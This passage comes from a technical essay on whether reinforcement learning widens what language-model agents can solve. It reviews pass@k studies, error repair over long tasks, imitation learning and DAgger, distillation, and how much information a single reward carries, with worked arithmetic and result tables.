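The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts, picked from the $n$, that contain only failures. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts at the date bug passed. Of the 70 possible groups of four attempts, 15 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is $1 - 15/70$, or about 0.79. Using 2/8 for $p$ instead gives 0.68. That method's estimates are too low on average, whereas the formula above is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions.

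A benchmark score averages results over all tasks. Suppose a model tries to fix each of four bugs 64 times before RL and 64 times after. The table shows how many attempts succeed on each bug, with two possible results of training.

| | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 | Bug 4 | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 32 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 18.75% | 75% |
| After RL, result A | 56 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 37.5% | 75% |
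| After RL, result B | 60 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 50% |

Pass@1 doubles in both cases. In result A, the model still solves the same three bugs, but more often. In result B, it no longer solves bug 3, so it does worse than before when given 64 attempts.

A model's capability boundary is the set of tasks it can solve at least once, given enough attempts. Training expands the boundary if the model starts to solve a task like bug 4.

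### Curves that cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@k before and after RL with verifiable rewards. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and came mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with one from Llama. The tasks were programming problems and mathematics problems, some of the latter with pictures. The models had up to 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

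The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

The trade-off also appeared within a single training run. The next table follows a seven-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, with all scores in percent.

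| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Over the first 150 training steps, the share of new problems solved in one attempt rose 15 points, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, the first figure rose only three points and the second fell more than four. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, pass@256 on these new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of the six finished slightly above the base model's 69.1%. These results are good evidence that RL did not much widen the range of problems the model could solve, but weaker evidence that RL must narrow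 it, since most of the narrowing came late in training.

A model can also reach the right answer by guessing, which becomes more likely with hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain the result on GSM8K.

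They then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the solution. A low value means that the model found each token fairly likely. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the solutions that the base model itself tended to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the model choose existing lines of reasoning more often and taught it no new ones.

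That part of the evidence is thin, because it comes from only two problems, with 16 solutions per model for each. The lists of solved problems are also short. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In an excerpt from a coding benchmark, the trained model solved one problem that the base model didn't and failed four that it did. The crossing curves are more convincing because they recur across many models and benchmarks.

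None of these tests involved an agent. Even on the programming problems, the model had to give a single answer and could not run its code and revise it. Yue and colleagues suggest that training over many turns, in an environment that responds to the model's actions, might let a model go beyond its starting abilities.

### Why new solutions are rare, and how they could still appear

Their result is less surprising given silent groups, because GRPO can then learn only from problems that the model already solves some of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a problem with no correct attempt offers no successful reasoning to reinforce.

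If a model already solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256, according to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The model's chance of failing 256 times in a row is already only $(7/8)^{256}$, or about $10^{-15}$. But the training can still make the model's answers more alike and make it lose rare solutions to other problems.

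The average can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues followed problems that a seven-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began solving some of them early in ordinary training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. They scored each failure as −1, so a group containing only failures could still push the model away from its wrong answers. This requires an algorithm that, unlike plain GRPO, does not subtract the group's average score.

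Another reply is that the boundary shrinks at first and widens if training continues. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a model that chooses among three answers: a common one with a moderate reward, a rare one with a high reward, and a common one with no reward. If the algorithm subtracts the exact average reward, the expected update for each answer is proportional to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus that average.

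Suppose a model can give three answers. A moderate answer earns a reward of 0.5 and starts at 50% probability, a rare one earns 1 and starts at 1%, and a third earns 0 and starts at 49%. The average reward is 0.26, so the moderate answer's advantage (its reward minus the average) is 0.24 and the rare one's is 0.74. But training initially reinforces the moderate answer about 16 times as strongly, because the model samples it much more often. Later, the moderate answer may reach 98.5%, with the rare one still at 1%. The average reward is then slightly above 0.5, so the moderate answer's advantage is negative, and training favours the rare answer from then on.

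This depends on the rare answer getting a higher reward than the common one, but a verifier that gives 1 for any correct answer rewards rare and common solutions equally. Yao and colleagues reply that other terms in the update create differences between correct answers, but that is a less direct reason to expect the boundary to widen.

Their experiments vary the training method rather than the length of training. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a version of GRPO that learns only from attempts that scored below the group's average. On a 2025 mathematics competition, this raised pass@256 from 46.7% to 66.7%, while ordinary GRPO left it unchanged. Ordinary GRPO didn't lower pass@256 on any of their three mathematics competitions, but it did lower it from 100% to 90.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The training method can therefore change the boundary, but support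 for the claim that the ordinary method eventually widens it comes mainly from the theory and the toy example. When Chen and colleagues trained for 20 passes through their data, pass@256 on two harder benchmarks fell from 75.2% after the fifth pass to 70.6% after the last.

The most useful reply for understanding agents is that making each step more reliable can let a model finish tasks it almost never finished before, even if it learns no new kind of step. Suppose a task has five independent steps, and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes the task with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

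Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with invented systems of algebra, which the models could not have memorised. One system disguised ordinary addition as movements along a line, with numbers written in code. They used RL to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the tasks that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average success rate on those tasks was about 60%.

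This is good evidence that practice on the parts of a task can make the whole task achievable, but it also shows how much the dispute depends on definitions. Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, although their explanation assumes that the base model could already perform each step. In the five-step example, a base model would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time but succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time, so whether it is judged to have the ability would probably depend on how many attempts the test allows. The training also made the models worse at some operations, especially Llama and Gemma.

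### Agents that need one search to plan the next

An agent's success depends on how many attempts it gets and how many turns it may take in each. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", for example, an agent normally has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each may take at most $T$ turns. With $T=0$, the agent cannot search, and the measure becomes ordinary pass@k.

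They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and another with SFT, using the same 200 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset Search-R1 also used. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and each search returned one paragraph. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

In the main test, each model got 64 attempts at each question, with up to five turns per attempt. One hundred questions, such as comparisons of two people, needed two searches that could be planned in advance. Another 100 needed searches that depended on the results of earlier ones. The control was 100 mathematics problems, which the models attempted without a search tool. The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once.

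| Type of question | Base model | After SFT | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On dependent searches, the RL agent's curve differed from those Yue and colleagues reported. With one attempt, the agent solved 33.5% of the questions, compared with 36.3% for the base model. It moved ahead at around four attempts and led by four points at 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on these questions, while SFT reduced it.

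On the five questions that only the RL agent solved, the base model usually found the right first paragraph, but then rephrased its first question, made its second query too specific, or picked out the wrong name. The RL agent copied the right name into its second query. Across the RL agent's successful attempts, the base model assigned fairly high probability to the search queries and lower probability to the reasoning between them.

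Zhai and colleagues describe this as reweighting, in which RL makes the model's more successful existing strategies more likely. Their explanation is close to that of Yue and colleagues, although their headline claim is the opposite. The two groups disagree about whether a strategy counts as a new ability once it becomes common enough to produce an answer.

### Testing the gain of four questions

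A gain from 77 to 81 could easily be luck. A sign test ignores the questions that both models solved or both missed, and asks how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one in the remaining questions. For five gained and one lost, the two-sided probability is

$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{6}{0}+\binom{6}{1}}{2^6} = \frac{14}{64} \approx 0.22.$$

A result like this would appear more than one time in five even if training had made no difference. The split was the same on independent searches, so the comparison with the base model doesn't support the idea that RL helps especially when searches depend on each other. Together, the two kinds of search gave ten gained and two lost ($p \approx 0.04$). That is better evidence for a small general gain in search, though nobody planned the combined test in advance.

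The control shows how much these counts can vary. RL gained three mathematics problems and lost three, for no net change. SFT on examples of searching gained five and lost none, with a $p$ of about 0.06. By this test, the evidence that search examples taught the model mathematics is stronger than the evidence that RL expanded its ability on dependent searches. Few people would believe the mathematics result, so there is good reason to be cautious about the RL result too.

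Some other checks are mildly encouraging. Zhai and colleagues generated new attempts with limits of one, two and three turns, and the RL agent also led the base model on dependent searches at each limit. But the agent solved 78 questions 150 steps before the end of training and 81 at the end, so three of its four extra questions came in the last 150 steps.

Zhai and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty by simulating new attempts from each question's observed success rate. They estimated that two to eight questions could be solved only by the RL agent and one to five only by the base model, so the ranges overlap. The method also treats a question with no successes in 64 attempts as impossible, so it cannot account for the possibility that the base model was unlucky. A model's simulated total can therefore fall below the number of questions it actually solved but never exceed it, and the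 range for the RL agent, 74 to 80, excludes the observed 81.

The comparison with SFT looks firmer. On dependent searches, the RL agent solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved one that the RL agent missed ($p \approx 0.02$). But this may not have been a fair test of imitation, because Zhai and colleagues built the SFT examples from HotPotQA's annotations, which list the paragraphs that contain the evidence. Each example consisted of searches for the exact titles of the right paragraphs, joined by short stock phrases, and never included a failed search.

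A model trained on such tidy examples would learn little about what to do when its own search failed. The SFT model also tried fewer different sequences of queries, about 15 per question compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the RL agent. It learned from one example per question, while the RL agent made 80 attempts per question during training. The result shows that RL beat fine-tuning on these particular examples. Fine-tuning on the agent's own successful rollouts, as Golubev and colleagues did, would have been a stronger alternative.

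The questions are an imperfect test of dependent searching. With only one search per attempt, the base model answered 67 of the 100 correctly at least once, so many of them didn't require a second search. Guessing is also a problem because comparison questions often have only two plausible answers. The SFT model solved 67 of the comparison questions at least once without searching.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they used one small model, one search tool and very few training questions. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also finds a wider boundary after RL, on four other interactive benchmarks. The next section covers its explanation. RL plausibly expands what agents can do in practice, but the HotPotQA experiment is too small to establish this.

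### Impossible or very rare

Part of this difficulty would remain in a much larger experiment. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts about 53% of the time. If two identical models each try such a question 64 times, there is about a 25% chance that only the first solves it and a 25% chance that only the second does. On 20 such questions, luck alone would produce about five apparent gains and five apparent losses.

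More attempts reduce this problem but can't remove it, because no number of failures can show that a model's true success rate is zero. If a model fails all 64 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That limit falls to about 2.3% after 128 failures and about 0.3% after 1,024.

Allowing unlimited attempts also creates a problem, because the boundary would then include almost everything, both before and after training. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, unless the sampling software removes the unlikely ones. With enough attempts, it would eventually write any correct answer that fits within its length limit. Yue and colleagues make the same point about picking tokens entirely at random. A useful boundary therefore has to specify a number of attempts, and researchers who choose different numbers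 can disagree about whether the same training added an ability.

The choice of $k$ also affects how to interpret Rush's evidence that Composer 2 learned new solutions, and the similar rise that Golubev and colleagues saw with ten attempts. If a model's chance of fixing a bug in a single attempt rises from 5% to 20%, its pass@10 rises from 40% to 89% through reliability alone. The curves of Yue and colleagues often crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so a rise at ten attempts isn't enough to show that an agent can solve problems its base model can't.

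For a user who gets one attempt, reliability matters more than where the curves cross. In the five-step example, RL cuts the average number of attempts per success from about 410 to six. With the base model, the user would have to pay for hundreds of attempts and find the one that worked, which is hard without a reliable test.

The boundary matters more to anyone who can run many attempts and check them automatically. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most valuable on problems a model solves only occasionally, so losing those problems can make the model less useful for search even if its one-attempt score improves. The boundary also matters to developers planning another round of RL, because a bug that the model fixes once in ten thousand attempts will almost always produce a silent group.

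## Why long tasks favour practice over imitation

In the five-step example above, RL made a nearly impossible task achievable by making each step more reliable. An agent can gain almost as much by getting better at noticing and repairing its errors, even if its first attempt at each step doesn't improve. Longer tasks give it more errors to repair. Demonstrations teach this skill badly because the expert who produced them seldom made the mistakes the learner will make.

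### The arithmetic of repair

If an agent gets each of $T$ steps right with probability $p$, and any mistake makes the task fail, the agent succeeds with probability $p^T$. With $p = 0.95$ and 20 steps, that is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

Now suppose the agent still gets 5% of its steps wrong, but repairs 80% of those errors before they do any damage. Its effective success rate per step is $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.99$, so its chance of finishing a 20-step task is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. The agent completes more than twice as many tasks, although its first attempt at each step is no better than before. Even if its first attempts succeeded only 93% of the time, the same repair rate would give it a 75% chance of finishing.

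The relative benefit of repair grows with the length of the task. Repair raises the success rate from 8% to about 60% over 50 steps, and from 0.6% to 37% over 100 steps.

These figures assume that the agent has turns to spare. If each repair takes one extra turn and the agent has exactly 20 turns, any repair leaves it too few turns to finish, so its success rate stays at 36%. One spare turn raises it to 66%, two to 78% and three to 81%.

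The formula also assumes the steps are independent, which is doubtful for language models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy per step still fell as the steps accumulated, and they made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models had the same problem, although reasoning before each answer reduced it. An uncorrected error may therefore do more harm than the formula implies. Even a repaired error stays in the context, where it could make the next one more likely.

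An agent also has to notice an error before it can fix it. The agent with the date bug discovered the problem with the year 1900 because a test failed. An agent that sent money to the wrong Alice might receive only a confirmation, with no sign of the mistake.

### Mistakes that demonstrations leave out

SFT trains a model on situations that an expert reached. If the expert always opens the right file, every later step in the training data starts with the right file open. When the model opens the wrong one, it must continue from a history unlike anything it has trained on. This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called covariate shift.

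Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a learner imitates an expert, its expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert would reach. If it met only such situations, it would make $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps. But its first mistake may lead to an unfamiliar situation, where it gets every remaining step wrong. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

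With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 20 steps, a learner that stayed in familiar situations would make 0.2 mistakes on average, and one that never recovered from its first mistake would make about 2.0. Over 40 steps, the averages would be 0.4 and about 7.2, so doubling the task's length doubles the first learner's mistakes and nearly quadruples the second's.

The remedy is to train the learner in the situations it reaches itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a method for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and these answers are added to the training data for the next round. If $\varepsilon$ now stands for the learner's error rate in its own situations, the learner's total loss exceeds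 the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

Like DAgger, RL trains the model on its own rollouts, which contain its mistakes. But in RL no expert shows the model what to do about those mistakes, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over.

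The quadratic bound is also a worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour and uses one set of parameters for every step. Under these assumptions, the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only linearly with the number of steps when every step earns a reward. When the whole attempt earns one bounded score, the shortfall doesn't grow with the number of steps. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitation did no worse on longer tasks.

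A coding agent receives a single pass or fail, which is the favourable case for imitation. But a model with a few billion parameters may be unable to represent the behaviour of a teacher ten times its size. Language-model teachers also choose their actions partly at random, and with such teachers the error can again grow quadratically with task length if every step is rewarded. The theory therefore explains how imitation can fail on long tasks, but can't predict how badly it will fail for a particular agent.

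For coding agents, the measured loss is moderate. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that the histories of a student model and an expert drift further apart as a rollout continues. They then let the student start each task and handed the task to the expert at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one rollout, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug, and the expert then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. The researchers kept the rollouts that passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's part.

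Compared with training on complete expert rollouts, this method improved results on SWE-bench Verified by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model solved 40.0% of the issues, so the gains amount to a few percentage points.

Training on the student's own rollouts is not enough by itself. When Lauffer and colleagues fine-tuned a student on its own successful attempts, its performance sometimes fell sharply. Some of those attempts contained long runs of nearly identical commands, typically to read one file piece by piece, and the training reinforced this repetition. The same kind of training had helped Golubev and colleagues' model, which was still making many formatting errors beforehand. Lauffer's students had already learned from an expert, so they had fewer easy errors left to fix.

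### Better after a mistake than before one

RL could raise an agent's success rate by improving its ordinary actions or by making its errors less damaging. Zhu and colleagues separated these effects by comparing Qwen3-4B before and after RL in identical situations. They trained the model with GRPO on 16 attempts per task.

The researchers could score individual actions reliably in two environments. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and a program can calculate the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, reads the test results and revises it, so they scored each submission by the share of tests it passed. They took equal numbers of situations from each model's rollouts, then sampled 16 actions per model in each situation and averaged their scores. They also created situations that followed an error.

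| Comparison of the two models | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations in which the RL model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Situations after an injected error in which it acted better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base model's success rate when continuing after the error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| RL model's success rate when continuing after the error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In ordinary situations, the trained model's actions were no better on average and perhaps slightly worse. After an error, it usually chose better actions and finished the task more often. Similarly, in the repair example, the agent's overall success rises although its first attempts do not improve.

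The errors were artificial. In FrozenLake, a random move took the agent further from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model edited the program until it passed fewer tests. Zhu and colleagues call these artificial errors proxies. They also ran a more natural test on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, with 191 partial rollouts in which one of the two models had itself made a faulty tool call. The trained model corrected the fault in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model. In AppWorld, the agent trained with LOOP also gave up less often after a failed call.

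During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole attempts gradually rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single actions gradually fell by 0.097. A plausible reason is that GRPO's reward scores a rollout that submits a bad program and then fixes it the same as one that succeeds immediately, so the training puts little pressure on the model to be right the first time.

Repair may also explain why the agents' capability boundary widened. On Terminal-Bench, Zhu and colleagues measured how unlikely each action was under the base model, using the negative logarithm of its probability. The average was 12.20 for the RL model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, so the trained agent was mostly taking steps that were also plausible under the base model. For whole successful rollouts, they calculated the logarithm of the ratio of the rollout's probability under the trained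 model to its probability under the base model. This was about 228 for the RL agent's rollouts and 26 for the base model's, so a rollout can consist of plausible steps and still be one that the base model would almost never produce.

The second comparison is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests. The ratio covers everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, so a harmless change of phrasing repeated over dozens of turns would also raise it. Comparing rollouts of similar length still left a difference of about 186, so length is not the main cause, but wording could be.

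### What the experiment can say about planning

These results give little support to the idea that RL taught the agents to plan. The exact value of a move in FrozenLake already accounts for everything that can follow it, so a model that had learned to look further ahead should have chosen better moves in ordinary situations.

Both scores could miss some kinds of planning, though. The value of a FrozenLake move assumes perfect play afterwards, so a model that sometimes makes mistakes would score lower for taking a longer route away from the holes, even though that might be the wiser choice. The DeepCoder-MT score depends only on the current program, so submitting one that failed more tests but revealed where the fault was would count as a bad action. The agents clearly recovered better, and they may also have planned better in ways that neither score could detect.

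The experiment also doesn't settle LeCun's claim that an agent needs to predict the results of its actions, because an agent loses only a turn for a bad submission in DeepCoder-MT. Zhu and colleagues warn about financial and database operations, where an agent may have no chance to repair a mistake.

The comparison also leaves out imitation, because it covers only the model before and after RL. The SFT model of Zhai and colleagues can't provide the missing comparison, because its examples contained no failed searches. The models were also small, with four or eight billion parameters, and the environments were much simpler than a large repository or a live website.

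### When the turns run out

If much of the benefit of RL comes from repair, the benefit should shrink when the agent has few turns. Zhu and colleagues tested this by limiting the number of turns and telling the model how many it had left. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts. Each cell gives the result with a quarter of the maximum number of turns, then with the maximum.

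| Benchmark and maximum turns | Base model | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 | 30.3 / 61.6 | 28.7 / 72.4 | 37.6 / 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 | 34.0 / 48.3 | 29.2 / 59.0 | 38.1 / 61.2 |
| BFCL, 24 | 3.0 / 26.4 | 2.5 / 30.2 | 8.5 / 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries), 10 | 23.1 / 33.5 | 23.1 / 46.0 | 28.9 / 47.5 |

The agent trained with ordinary GRPO beat the base model on every benchmark when it could use all its turns. With only a quarter of the turns, it beat the base model on none of them and trailed by almost five points on DeepCoder-MT. The eight-billion-parameter version trailed its base model on all four. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks can't be completed in so few turns, but both models scored well below the highest possible result. The programming and database tasks can in principle be solved in a single turn.

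BudgetMix, the method in the last column, changes only the turn limit during training. For each task, it randomly picks one of ten limits, from 10% to 100% of the maximum. The prompt states the limit, and all attempts in a group share it. An attempt that runs out of turns earns nothing, so when the limit is tight, the model can earn the reward only by getting things right early.

Across four benchmarks, two model sizes and three algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by an average of 7.5 points when agents had a quarter of the turns and 5.3 points when they had half. It also did slightly better when they had all the turns, and the quality of single actions no longer declined. The weakness therefore seems to come from always training with plenty of turns, which a developer can change, rather than from RL itself. Rewards for individual steps also helped on FrozenLake, where a program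 can score each move exactly, but were less useful in programming.

### Imitation first, then practice

An agent needs some successes to learn from practice, and imitation is often the most efficient way to get them. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) examined how to divide a compute budget between imitation and practice. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced successful demonstrations, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The study then started RL with GRPO from several points during the SFT stage. It tried 1,370 configurations because the results depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate.

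The agents worked on MiniWoB++, a set of 30 web tasks that good agents complete in two to five steps, and WorkArena, a set of 33 office tasks that take three to ten steps. The table gives success rates in percent, first for new versions of the training tasks and then for tasks not used in training.

| Model | MiniWoB++, new versions | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new versions | WorkArena, new tasks |
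|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| RL only | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| SFT only | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Teacher | 63.2 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |

Imitation alone beat RL alone everywhere, and the student model did best with both. But on new WorkArena tasks, adding RL to SFT raised the student's score by only 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

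The combination also used less compute. On MiniWoB++, SFT alone reached its best score after about 11 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). Runs that switched to RL matched this after about six, or 55% of the compute. The totals include the compute used to generate the teacher's failed demonstrations, which the project discarded. The best time to switch was early in SFT, but not at the very start.

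One result complicates the argument that long tasks favour practice. RL improved on SFT by 12 points on new versions of the shorter MiniWoB++ tasks, but by only seven on the longer WorkArena ones. Fourteen of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained completely unsolved, which the paper attributes to the limits of the teacher and to rewards that were too rare. Recovering from mistakes matters more on long tasks, but a first success is also harder to reach, which may be why the warm-up stage in OpenWebRL mattered most on hard tasks.

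The two stages may also fix different errors. An explicit message after an invalid action helped models that had skipped SFT, but not those that had been through it. The paper suggests SFT had already removed many common errors. In the repair example, imitation may do more to raise $p$, and RL may do more to help the agent recover when a step goes wrong, but no experiment here measured both effects in the same agent.

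### Learning from a better model

Imitation works best when a model has a much better one to copy. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared the methods on mathematics problems with single answers, using models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The smaller base model scored 62.6% on a standard test. Fine-tuning it on its own correct answers raised this only to 63.4%, while the version trained with RL scored 74.8%. Fine-tuning the base model on the RL version's correct answers raised its score to 74.2%, so imitation could copy nearly all of the improvement once RL had produced it.

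Distillation from a stronger model can also increase the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. DeepSeek had trained a small model on 800,000 responses from R1. On a 2025 competition, this model solved 70.0% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for its base model. In Kim and colleagues' tests of RL on other problems, this measure, pass@256, barely changed.

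They attribute the difference to new knowledge in R1's responses. To test this, they distilled a 32-billion-parameter model using only problems the small model could already solve at least once. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 68%, less than with RL, and the gain disappeared when both models had many attempts. But this training set contained at most 30,000 responses, so the difference may come partly from the amount of data. The problems also involved no tools or feedback, so the test can't show how well distillation teaches an agent to recover.

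On-policy distillation is better suited to agents because it combines the student's own rollouts with a signal on every token. The student attempts a task, and the teacher calculates the probability that it would have written each of the student's tokens. Each token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the score is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$. If the teacher gave it 0.9, the score is about $+0.6$. With the date bug, a good teacher would penalise the edit that broke the year 1900 but not the successful search, whereas GRPO treats both alike.

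*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) points out two drawbacks. The developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies with closed models usually don't provide. A weak student may also go wrong so early that the teacher mostly grades hopeless attempts. The paper's alternative is a version of DAgger that randomly picks the student or the teacher to take each turn, picking the teacher less often as training proceeds. On every turn, the teacher writes the action it would have taken, and the student learns to imitate it.

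The students had four and eight billion parameters and trained on real repositories, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, the students trained with on-policy distillation solved 23.4% and 26.2% of the issues, respectively, more than those trained with SFT or GRPO. Those trained with the DAgger version solved 27.3% and 29.8%.

The comparison with GRPO is not quite even. Li and colleagues ran GRPO on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, chosen to avoid silent groups, but used 2,338 tasks for their own method. GRPO also had no teacher during training. The results still make it hard to attribute the benefits of practice to RL alone, since a student can practise in situations its own actions lead to and learn from a teacher's advice instead of a score.

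All of these methods need a teacher that is better than the student. A laboratory training its strongest model may have to create that teacher with RL first, as DeepSeek did with its specialist models.

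## How one reward per attempt can be enough

A teacher that grades every token gives a student far more feedback than a test suite that grades a whole attempt with a single pass or fail. Information theory measures this feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. RL produced the gains in the earlier sections despite getting so few bits from each attempt, partly because it starts from a pretrained model. The rest of the explanation may be that a model needs very little information to make better use of skills it already has.

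### One bit for 10,000 tokens

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in RL. GPT-4 uses about 100,000 different tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits, and a model can learn at most that much from each token of text. Late in pretraining, when the model can already predict much of what comes next, Ord estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits. In RL, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a pass or fail worth at most one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt uses a million tokens, which lowers the bits per token by another factor of 100.

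The model wrote 12,000 tokens in one successful attempt to fix the date bug. Pretraining on a text of that length could supply about 36,000 bits of information, while the test result supplies at most one.

These are limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less. As a check, Ord divides GPT-4's storage by its training data and again gets about 3 bits per token. This calculation assumes about a trillion parameters, each holding some 30 useful bits, and about ten trillion tokens of text. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, which would reduce GPT-4's figure to 0.2 bits per token. That is still 2,000 times the per-token limit for a 10,000-token attempt, so the objection holds.

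A pass or fail is worth a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the most that one result can convey is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Success rate | Most information per attempt, in bits | Groups of eight with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99.6% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 83% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 0.008% |

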